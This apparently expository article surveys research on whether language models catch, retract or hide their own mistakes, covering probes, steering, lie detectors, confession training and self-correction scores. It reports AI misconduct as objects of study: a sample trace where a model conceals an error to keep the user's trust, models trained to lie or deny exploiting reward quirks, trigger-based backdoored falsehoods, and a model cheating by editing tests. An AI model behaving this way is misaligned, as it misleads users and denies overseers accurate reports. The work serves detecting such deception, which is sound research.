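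The scoring may also have favoured a second call, because a judge model accepted a claim if either the reference evidence or a new tool result supported it, and a second call produces new results. The judge was also stricter than people. It disagreed with the majority of three human labellers on 24 of 100 runs, and in 22 of those the majority thought the agent had completed the task.

Fetching the value again probably helped somewhat, because the researchers designed the test so that a second call could recover the right value. Of 147 runs with a second call, 87 recovered it and none got the planted value again. (In ordinary use, a faulty tool could well return the same wrong value twice, and the agent would need an independent source.) But the second call may account for much less than the full 27-point difference. When Zhang and colleagues told three models to question every tool result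 before using it, the models noticed more errors and made more second calls, but completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

A tester could measure the benefit directly by having software make the second call in a random half of the runs in which the agent notices a problem. Because chance would decide which runs received the new value, easier tasks couldn't explain a difference in success.

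### Diagnosis and criticism without repair

Agents also make errors when they use tools, such as calling the wrong one. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReflecTool-Bench to test whether models can correct such errors. It contains 968 dialogues in 10 subject areas, with errors planted in both the user's and the assistant's turns. Models must diagnose errors in someone else's dialogue in the first task, and detect and repair their own earlier mistakes in the second. Twelve models identified users' errors reliably but struggled with the assistant's, and they performed much worse on the second task than on the first.

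This resembles the blind spot that Tsui found in pure reasoning. But unlike the first task, the second uses the model's own mistakes and requires the model to repair them as well as find them. Either difference could cause a drop in the overall result. The benchmark scores detection and correction separately, so a tester can compare detection in the two tasks before attributing the drop to the model's trouble with its own mistakes.

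A model may break the same rule again even after it has been told it failed and can state the rule it broke. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models to write trick questions like those psychologists use to test whether people think past an obvious wrong answer. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy an existing test. At first, only 59 of the 256 questions were valid. The researchers told the models which questions had failed and had them explain the failure, write advice for themselves and try again.

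The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. But of the second attempts that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would produce a match in 74.7% of cases, so the models repeated their violations 10.7 percentage points more often than chance predicts. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and falsely wrote that it wasn't part of the existing tests. After reflecting, it made the same argument and chose the same riddle.

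The gain doesn't show that the advice was useful, either. Asking for replacements without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, having the model explain the failure, did somewhat better on average, but its advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. A tester should therefore include a plain retry and check each new attempt against the rule the model broke the first time.

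### Corrections that have to reach actions

In the pens order, the agent could rewrite its whole trace with the right price and the shop would still send 12 boxes. Starting again could make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that returning an agent to an earlier state does not undo its outside actions, so the agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each request a code that lets the shop recognise a repeat. But an agent rewrites its request each time, and the new version may not match the old code.

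*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* measures what happens when an agent's record doesn't match the real state of the task. The agents had to fill in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers paused 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, left that value in place, and changed only the record of the agent's actions. They then had two other models take over and measured how many of the next slots ended up with the right value.

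A note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Both the note and the rewritten record contained the correct value, so seeing it wasn't enough to raise the share. One likely reason is that the rewritten record made the slot look finished. The comparison is imperfect because the note and the rewritten record also differed in position and apparent author, and many runs reached the step limit.

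A wrong value can also survive in an agent's memory after the conversation has moved on. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of agents that handle images as well as text. It reports that 80% of the distorted values were still there at the end of the dialogue, and that the agents cited the distorted record in 97% of their wrong answers. A model asked to diagnose these failures found nothing wrong in two thirds of them. Even after feedback, it mostly attributed the failures to the step that produced the answer, because the stored record seemed to support that answer. Correcting only the answer would leave the wrong value in memory for the next question.

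A tester has to inspect the order system, the database and the agent's memory rather than rely on the agent's account. The meal-plan study took its cases from runs in which agents declared 1,074 tasks done. In 393 of those tasks, the plan still held a wrong value, although the agent's log showed that value as successfully entered.

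## Judging whether the model knew it was wrong

An agent that says a meal plan is finished when the plan still contains a wrong value may have missed the error, noticed it but left it out of its report, or tried to hide it. The user gets the same message in all three cases, so a tester needs evidence from outside the answer to judge whether the model was honest.

Suppose the user in the pens example receives "There are 53 pens" each time:

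| Case | What the trace might contain | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Error not detected | "12 × 5 = 50, and 3 more makes 53." | An honest mistake, as far as the trace shows |
| Error detected but not disclosed | "12 boxes hold 60, so 50 was wrong." | The model registered the error, but the reason for the wrong answer is unknown |
| Error detected and concealed | "50 was wrong, but the user will trust me less if I admit it. I'll stay with 53." | An attempt to mislead |

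### When a mismatch counts as deception

The second row is the easiest to misjudge, because a contradiction between the trace and the answer can look like a lie. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge model rules for this case. Before it calls a response deceptive, the judge must identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence points to a deliberate attempt rather than a mistake. A contradiction isn't sufficient, because a typo, a mix-up of option labels or unfinished reasoning could also produce one.

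The second row does not meet the last requirement. The user would form a false belief about the number of pens, but the model may have copied the wrong total into its answer by mistake. In the third row, the trace contains a motive for hiding the error, and the model then hides it in the answer. If the model had considered hiding the error but then answered 63, that would not count as deception under the rules.

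The rules also keep ordinary retractions from counting as deception. The judge has to compare the answer with the conclusion the model settled on, not with every tentative thought. So a model that writes 50, corrects it to 60 and answers 63 does not deceive anyone by leaving the 50 out of its answer.

When the evidence is unclear, the judge must return "none", which means only that it found too little evidence of deception. A model that misleads the user without writing down its reasons will often get this verdict. When the judge was compared with human labellers on clear cases, people agreed with 94% of its deception labels, and it found 89% of the responses that people called deceptive. Two newer models that applied the same rules to 600 responses agreed with the judge on only 80% and 82% of them. A tester should therefore have people read the borderline cases.

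### Wrong answers that the model had the facts to reject

A simple way to check what a model knows is to ask it about the disputed fact in a new conversation. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives good reason not to conclude from a correct answer there that the model knew its earlier answer was wrong.

The researchers asked models for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City, or for the child of a named parent. Models often get such questions wrong, as in the paper's example, where the model answers "Hillary Clinton". The researchers then asked separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's own replies contradicted the original question, so the model had the facts it needed to reject the answer. They then put the wrong answer back into the model's turn and let it continue,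 without asking it to check anything.

The models seldom withdrew these answers. On the questions with two conditions, Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 25.8% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.2%. On the questions about parents, the rates were between 1.5% and 14.8%. The standard for a withdrawal was also fairly loose, since the judge model counted replies that only mentioned a conflicting fact, such as a different birthplace.

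The three main models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama withdrew 53.0%. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because those models retract often but also explore unnecessary alternatives. The low rates are therefore a poor guide to how often today's reasoning models retract.

The wording of the question strongly affected how often the model withdrew wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 46.1% of them when the question began "Can you name", but only 5.8% when it ended "Just name one". The second wording probably encouraged the model to stop after the name. With the original wording, it stopped right after the name in 74% of cases. When the researchers added "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, the withdrawal rate rose from 25.8% to 57.4%.

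Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Adding "is" made almost no difference on the questions about parents. Qwen rarely stopped early on the questions with two conditions, but it still withdrew few answers.

### Reading a model's "belief" with a probe

While writing its wrong answer, the model may have internally represented the answer as right, or it may have represented it as wrong without mentioning the error. Yang and Jia used a *linear probe* to find out which was more likely. For every token, a model computes thousands of internal numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples.

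Here the examples were 2,400 answers to general-knowledge questions, half right and half wrong. A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state after a right answer. Yang and Jia call this score the model's belief at that moment.

They then applied the probe to the answers in their own test. It predicted whether the model would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Three measures of uncertainty, including how much the model's answers varied between attempts, predicted retraction little better than chance.

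Yang and Jia conclude that the models failed to retract because they momentarily "believed" their wrong answers, even though they could state facts that contradicted those answers when asked. If so, most of the missing retractions belong in the first row of the table, as errors the model did not detect. A correct reply in another conversation shows that the model can retrieve a fact, but not that it used the fact when it gave the wrong answer. For example, a model that has written "12 × 5 = 50" will very likely answer 60 if asked for the product in a new conversation, but that isn't evidence that it was hiding anything.

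### Changing the belief by steering

A probe can find a pattern that accompanies retraction without causing it. To test for a causal effect, Yang and Jia used *steering*, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it runs. They averaged the numbers after right answers, subtracted the average after wrong answers, and called the difference v. At the last token of each new answer, they added a multiple of v to the model's internal state h, or subtracted it:

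h′ = h ± αv

The constant α sets how strongly v is applied. Adding v makes the state more like the one after a right answer, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. When the researchers added v, the models withdrew almost no answers. When they subtracted it, the models withdrew more than 70% of all the answers in the test.

The table shows what subtracting v did on the questions with two conditions. The figures for right answers follow from the paper's results, since half the answers in these sets were right.

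| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn, before → after | Right answers withdrawn, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% → 92.7% | 2.8% → 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% → 83.6% | 1.5% → 81.9% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% → 76.2% | 0.2% → 70.2% |

Steering made the models retract nearly every answer, right or wrong. This is good evidence that this part of the internal state influences retraction, but steering didn't help the models choose which answers to retract. The result also doesn't show whether "belief" is the right name for what the researchers changed, since the steering direction might represent something simpler, such as how well a name seems to fit the question.

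Subtracting v raised the retraction rate partly by keeping Llama writing. Llama then almost never stopped right after the name, and it often added details, such as a birthplace, that conflicted with the question. But subtracting v also raised the rate when the word "is" already forced the model to continue, so it must do more than prevent an early stop.

To make steering useful, Yang and Jia used a second probe to assess each answer and steered the model based on the result. Llama then withdrew 74% of its wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones. When trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers, it withdrew 85% of its wrong answers and about 24% of its right ones. Both methods catch far more errors than the unaltered model does, but if most of a product's answers are right, the false retractions could do more harm than the correct ones do good.

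A small test on school mathematics shows why a steering experiment needs a control. The researchers took 188 wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and steered the model around the first wrong token. Steering towards "wrong" led to the right final answer in 37.8% of cases. Steering towards "right", which should have made the model keep its error, also led to the right answer in 17.6% of cases. Nearly half the apparent benefit may therefore have come from disturbing the calculation, regardless of the steering direction.

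### A hidden signal in wrong reasoning

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) claim that models detect their own reasoning errors and conceal them. They trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether its solution to a competition problem would be wrong. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

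For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read the model's internal state after only the first step of the solution reached 0.787, while a program that used the words of the same step reached 0.590. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.87 for its right solutions and 4.55 for its wrong ones, so the ratings would have given a user little warning of an error.

The probe may well detect information in the model's internal state that the text lacks, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate of 0.787 comes from 89 solutions and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.840. The program that analyzed the text used only word frequencies, so a reader who followed the mathematics might have found more.

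The signal also seems unlikely to represent awareness of an error. Yuan and colleagues point out that it is present before any error appears in the text. A model can't have detected a mistake it hasn't made yet, so the early signal looks more like a prediction that the model will get the problem wrong. A probe could make that prediction just by detecting that a problem is hard.

To rule out difficulty as the explanation, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Across 18 problems, Qwen2.5-3B's wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.481 and its right ones 0.278. The difference was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model. For the one reasoning model tested, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, but with only 14 problems that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the score reflects error rather than difficulty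 is therefore weakest for reasoning models, the kind testers now care about most.

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways to use the signal to improve answers:

- **Steering away from error** raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and strong steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- **Choosing among 12 solutions by probe score** gave the 3-billion-parameter model 62% accuracy, while a majority vote gave 75%.
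- **Asking for another attempt** every time lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the first answer really was wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Copying in internal states from a correct solution** made the smaller model's accuracy fall from 65% to 35%. Mixing the two states equally reduced it to zero.

They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate an error but doesn't affect the reasoning. The last experiment is weak support for this, because copying in foreign states made the output incoherent. Such a blunt change would probably harm the output even if the signal did affect the reasoning.

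Yang and Jia's success at steering does not necessarily conflict with these failures, because they usually measured whether a model withdrew its answer, while Yuan and colleagues measured whether it reached the right one. Changing a model's internal state could make it withdraw its answer without helping it find a better one. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether steering made their models admit errors more often.

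### Whether a probe reading is knowledge

People usually say someone knew a claim was false only if that knowledge could have affected what they said. A probe shows that researchers can extract some information from the model's internal state, but the model may not use that information.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a probe that separated true statements from false ones with 77% accuracy in an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. They then removed the direction the probe relied on while the model answered questions containing a planted falsehood, but this never restored the right answer. Removing the direction for the false word restored it in 11 of 25 cases, and removing a random direction never did.

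The test is a slightly unfair evaluation of the probe, since removing a signal for truth is an odd way to make a model more truthful. But it shows that information can be readable inside a model without being what keeps the model from giving the right answer. The test used one small model and 25 cases, so it can't establish how common this is.

Testing whether a probe detects lies is harder still, because the tester needs examples in which the model certainly believes the opposite of what it states. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it or might repeat the words by reflex, and neither would be a lie. They also require the model to know, during the conversation in which it makes the claim, that the claim is false. The separate questions alone wouldn't show that Yang and Jia's wrong answers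 meet this requirement.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained models whose hidden beliefs appear in their reasoning traces. One model believes that the user is female, and it uses feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its trace that it should deny knowing, and then does so.

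The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it cleared. Guessing would score 50%. The first column covers models that lied because a prompt told them to.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

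A judge model that read the reasoning traces scored 82% on the trained liars, but the researchers had kept only lies where the trace showed the model's hidden belief, which made the judge's task easier. Some of the drop in the table comes from the cut-off scores rather than the probes. The first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. A tester who has known examples from the model might do better by choosing a new cut-off. Cooney and colleagues still conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

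In a retraction test, a probe is most useful for choosing which transcripts to read. If the probe gives a wrong answer a high error score, a person can check the trace for signs that the model noticed the error. The score alone isn't enough evidence to classify a mistake as concealment.

### Asking the model how confident it is

Most users can't inspect a model's internal state, but anyone can ask how confident it is. The question could mean how likely the answer is to be true or how firmly the model would defend it. Asad and colleagues asked about the two separately.

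One study used scenarios that pressured models to mislead without asking for a false answer. For Qwen3-32B, a low stated probability that the answer was true separated deceptive responses from the others with an AUROC of 0.88 on one set and 0.86 on another. Reluctance to defend the answer separated them less well, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72. A tester should therefore ask the model how likely its answer is to be true.

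In a new conversation that contained only the question and the answer, the models still gave deceptive answers a lower probability than other answers. This makes it less likely that the lower probabilities were just part of the role the models had been playing.

Yuan and colleagues found almost no difference in stated confidence between right and wrong solutions, but their models had no reason to mislead anyone. A model will tend to rate an honest mistake highly because it has no reason to doubt it. A low stated probability may therefore be a better sign of a misleading answer than of an honest mistake, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

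High stated confidence doesn't rule out deception either. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average probabilities of 84% and 87%. They may have come to treat the false answers as true or just learned to report high confidence in them, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

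### Training a model to confess

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to report their own faults in what they call *confessions*. After the model answers, it is prompted for a second output. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model uses this output to report how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners, and what it was unsure about.

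The confession is rewarded separately from the task. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that researchers added a confession stage to a quarter of GPT-5's training runs, and that a judge model graded the confession only on its accuracy. Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests and cheats by editing them. If it confesses, it earns the honesty reward and keeps any reward it got for passing. If it denies cheating, it gains nothing extra. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers comparing this to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can turn itself in without giving up what it gained.

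This arrangement removes a reason to hide the fault but leaves the reward for the fault in place. *OpenAI навчила ChatGPT визнавати власні помилки*, a Ukrainian trade-press report from highload.tech, states that confessions reveal violations without preventing them. Punishing the model for what it confesses might reduce the violations, but it could also teach the model to stop confessing, so the researchers kept confession training separate from the training that improves the model's abilities.

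The same report gives a 4.4% rate of missed confessions in stress tests, where the model broke a rule and didn't admit it, but doesn't make clear what the percentage is a share of. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs. A rate of 4.4% of violations would mean about 4 missed confessions, while 4.4% of all runs would mean 44, nearly half the violations. A tester who reports such a figure should state the denominator and also give the share of runs without violations in which the model falsely confessed.

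ML Safety Newsletter attributes all the observed failures to confess to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. This is encouraging, but such a judgement needs the evidence described above. It also points to a limit of the method, since a model can confess only to faults it recognises. If Yang and Jia are right that models often believe their wrong answers when they give them, an honest confession would omit many of those errors, unless the request to confess prompts the model to recheck its work.

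Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put the self-report in a separate part of the model. They trained a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model answers and switched on when it reviews its answer, so training them can't change the answers.

They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for mentioning the populations of countries, and to deny doing so. Without the additional weights, the model never admitted this when asked. With them, it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly left 95.3% of the others unflagged. A version of the model that hadn't learned the quirks flagged only 46.1% of the affected answers from the text. The additional weights therefore probably drew on information that the text alone didn't provide.

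Half the answers in that test were affected. If only 100 in 10,000 were affected, the same rates would mean about 97 correct detections and about 465 false alarms, so someone would have to check each admission before treating it as evidence that the model had hidden a fault.

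## Turning the results into scores

After labelling the transcripts, the tester knows whether each provisional answer was right, whether the model retracted it, and what the user finally received. These counts are enough to compute most of the scores that researchers use. Here they are for model A, an invented model that answered 1,000 questions:

| Provisional answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Withdrawn without a replacement | Total |
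|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 792 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Wrong | 60 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 852 | 108 | 40 | 1,000 |

Model A initially gave 200 wrong answers. It retracted 100 of them, repairing 60 and withdrawing 40, and did not retract the other 100. It also retracted 8 right answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

### Recall and precision

*Retraction recall* is the share of wrong answers that the model retracts. *Retraction precision* is the share of its retractions that concern wrong answers. Yang and Jia define them like this:

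Recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

Precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all retractions

Model A's recall is 100/200, or 50%, and its precision is 100/108, or 92.6%.

Recall alone can't distinguish good judgement from frequent retraction. Suppose model C also starts with 800 right answers, but retracts half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Its recall is 50%, the same as model A's. But it retracts 400 right answers along with 100 wrong ones, so its precision is only 20%, which is also the share of its provisional answers that were wrong. A model that retracts at random will on average have a precision equal to its error rate, so the tester should compare the two.

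Precision also depends on the share of wrong answers in the test. Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 90.1% on Yang and Jia's questions with two conditions, where half the answers were wrong. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, and the model had retracted wrong and right answers at the same rates as before, its precision would have been about 50%. The tester should therefore also report the share of right answers retracted, which is 1% for model A and 50% for model C.

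When false retractions are rare, small labelling errors can distort their count. In Yang and Jia's study, the judge model agreed with people on 77 of 80 replies. In model A's test, a judge that wrongly marked another 1% of the 800 right answers as retracted would double the count from 8 to 16.

### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced two scores that show how revision changes accuracy. The *Confidence Level* (CL) is the share of initially right answers that are still right after revision. The *Critique Score* (CS) is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Despite its name, CL does not measure the confidence a model states. For model A, CL is 792/800, or 0.99, and CS is 60/200, or 0.30.

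Every right final answer was either right from the start or wrong at first and then repaired. If Acc1 is the accuracy before revision, the first group makes up Acc1 × CL of all questions and the second makes up (1 − Acc1) × CS. Adding them gives the accuracy after revision:

Acc2 = Acc1 × CL + (1 − Acc1) × CS

For model A, this is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.852. Subtracting Acc1 from both sides shows when revision helps:

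Acc2 − Acc1 = (1 − Acc1) × CS − Acc1 × (1 − CL)

The first term is the gain from repairs and the second is the loss from spoiled answers. Accuracy stays the same when CS equals (1 − CL) multiplied by Acc1/(1 − Acc1). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this multiplier rises from 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than 1 in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

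Other papers use different names for the same quantities. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls 1 − CL the harm rate and CS the recovery rate. Reitich calls them the corruption rate and the correction rate, and notes that Liu and Meng derived the same equations independently.

CS doesn't measure retraction, because it counts silent corrections and leaves out withdrawn answers, such as model A's 40. Recall includes those withdrawn answers but excludes silent corrections. If model A had made 30 of its 60 repairs silently, its CS would still be 0.30, but its recall would fall to 35%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports such a gap. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected only 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model must have corrected many errors that it hadn't detected when asked.

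### What the 2024 study found

Yang and colleagues measured CL and CS in 11 models by asking each question again after the first answer. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for five of these models on school word problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CL | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 |
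| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its accuracy fell while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose. This happened because GPT-4 Turbo started with more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. The Llama models changed their answers readily, while the Qwen models seldom did.

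Changing the wording of the request moved CL and CS in opposite directions. With Llama3-8B, averaged over three sets of questions, asking again gave a CL of 90.9% and a CS of 29.3%. A prompt that encouraged confidence gave 96.2% and 14.6%, and one that encouraged criticism gave 67.8% and 48.7%. This trade-off is a reason to publish both scores together, although these models are now old and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

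To compare models with different starting accuracies, the paper also combines the results into a *Relative Self-Correction Score*:

RSS = (Acc2 − Acc1²) / (2 × Acc1 − 2 × Acc1²)

The score is 0.5 when accuracy doesn't change, higher when accuracy rises and lower when it falls. Model A scores 0.66. But a model that never changes an answer scores 0.5, and a model that ignores its first answer and tries again also scores 0.5 on average, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

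CL and CS can also make a model appear to judge its answers when it doesn't. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets the easy ones right in 90% of attempts and the hard ones in 10%. If it ignores its first answer and tries again, accuracy will stay at 50%, but CL will be 82% and CS will be 18%, because the questions it got right the first time are mostly the easy ones.

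In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found that models' revisions are often hard to distinguish from fresh attempts. They showed five models their own first answers to 709 four-option mathematics questions and let them revise. For four models, revision was not significantly better or worse than a fresh attempt, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was slightly worse. People who followed the same procedure improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average, so revision could help on these questions. A tester should therefore publish CL and CS for a fresh attempt alongside the scores for revision.

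### Revising over many rounds

A product could ask the model to revise its answer repeatedly. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out where accuracy would end up if CL and CS stayed the same in every round. Accuracy stops changing when a round returns the same value it started with. Call that value L:

L = L × CL + (1 − L) × CS

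L × (1 − CL + CS) = CS

L = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and L by CL − CS. For model A, L is 0.30/0.31, or 96.8%, and accuracy would reach about 94% after five rounds. The formula for L doesn't include the starting accuracy, so two models with the same CL and CS would approach the same limit.

Yang and colleagues calculated CL and CS from a single round, used them to predict the next rounds, and compared the predictions with five real rounds. The curves matched closely in the combinations of model and task they tried. However, they directly checked whether CL and CS stay constant for only one model, Llama3-8B, where both barely changed.

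CS will probably fall in other cases too. Suppose 60 of model A's 200 wrong answers are slips that it always repairs, and the other 140 are errors that it never repairs. CS is 0.30 in the first round but almost zero in the second, because the repairable errors are gone. Accuracy would then stay near 85% instead of rising towards 96.8%. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repairing programs, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. If that holds for other kinds of question, first-round CS will often overestimate CS in later rounds.

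In one test in the 2025 paper, the researchers set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, and it always approached the same final value. This seems to support the formula but doesn't settle this point, because the same thing would happen if each question had its own fixed rates and therefore its own limit. The average of those limits needn't equal the limit calculated from the overall CL and CS.

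The limit can also be below the starting accuracy. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on the word problems fell with each round. A tester who wants to recommend several rounds should therefore run them and report CL and CS for each.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose model B gets 852 of the 1,000 questions right at first and never retracts an answer, and model C does not replace the answers it retracts. An *undisclosed error* is a wrong final answer given to the user without a warning.

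| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 80.0% | 85.2% | 80.0% |
| Retraction recall | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Retraction precision | 92.6% | none to measure | 20% |
| CL | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| CS | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Right at the end | 85.2% | 85.2% | 40.0% |
| Withdrawn | 4.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Undisclosed errors | 10.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

Models A and B deliver the same number of right answers. The difference is that model A withdraws 40 answers where model B gives 40 more undisclosed errors. Which is better depends on what each outcome costs the user. Let E be the cost of an undisclosed error, W the cost of a withdrawn answer, and k the cost per question of model A's extra computation. For 1,000 questions:

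Cost of A = 108E + 40W + 1,000k

Cost of B = 148E

Model A is cheaper if E − W is more than 25k. Suppose an undisclosed error costs £10 because someone acts on it, a withdrawn answer costs £2 because a person has to look it up, and the extra computation costs 5p per question. Model A then costs £1,210 and model B costs £1,480. If a person checks every answer anyway, an undisclosed error might cost only £2.50. Model A would then cost £400 and model B £370, because model A's extra computation would cost more than its disclosures save.

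Model C has the fewest undisclosed errors of the three because it withdraws half its answers. At equal computing costs, it would be cheaper than model A only if an undisclosed error cost more than 57.5 times as much as a withdrawn answer. So a low rate of undisclosed errors can't be judged without knowing how many answers the model withdrew.

Zhang gives a similar formula for deciding whether to revise at all. It counts the repaired answers, then subtracts λ times the number of spoiled ones and a penalty for computation. Model A repairs 60 answers and spoils 8, so without the computation penalty, revision is worthwhile unless spoiling a right answer counts more than 7.5 times as much as repairing a wrong one. The formula has no term for withdrawn answers, so anyone testing retraction would need to add one. Zhang's experiments weight repaired and spoiled answers equally and leave out the computation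 penalty.

A product can save computation by revising only some answers. Zhang trained small programs to decide from the first answer whether the model should revise it. On a set of yes/no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% when the program decided. But on questions about cause and effect, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the program left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, but they show why a tester should compare selective revision with both never revising and always revising, since a comparison with only one could make a poor program look good.

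### How the scores can mislead

A model can raise its recall by making errors that are easy to retract. Suppose a new version of model A makes 100 additional errors, then retracts and repairs every one. It now starts with 700 right answers and retracts 200 of its 300 wrong ones. Recall rises from 50% to 67%, precision from 92.6% to 96.2%, and CS from 0.30 to 0.53, but the final answers are only as good as before. Training that rewards retractions could unintentionally teach a model to make such errors. The change is visible in accuracy before revision, which falls from 80% to 70%.

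The same effect can make a strong model look bad at correcting itself. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the DeepSeek model was the most accurate of the three tested, with 94% of its first answers right, but it corrected the lowest share of its errors, only 16.7%. A strong model's remaining errors may be the hard ones, so its low correction rate doesn't show that it is worse at correcting a given error. Planting the same errors for each model would give a fairer comparison.

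CS is especially easy to raise when there are few possible answers. Changing a wrong answer at random corrects it a third of the time when there are four options, and every time on a yes/no question. Yang and colleagues trained one small model only on examples in which a wrong answer had to be changed. On yes/no questions, its CS was 98.9% and its CL was 1.3%, because it had learned to reverse nearly every answer. Its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%.

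The answer format also affects real revision. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answering multiple-choice questions reliably kept their right answers but corrected few wrong ones. When they wrote answers freely, they could correct more but were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Scores from the two formats therefore aren't comparable.

A net change in accuracy can hide how many right answers revision spoils. On school word problems, Zhang found that revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 that had been right (19.1%). The first score is surprisingly low, since the older Llama3-8B started at 71.0% in the 2024 study, so some of the corrections may have come from answers that the software could read only the second time. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test,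 revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models. The published net loss was 2.1%, and it was largest on the easy questions, where the models had the most right answers to spoil.

The rates may be impossible to recover from the totals alone. For example, Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200. Reitich shows that the model may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and changed eight right ones to wrong, or corrected all nine and changed 17 right ones to wrong. CS could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

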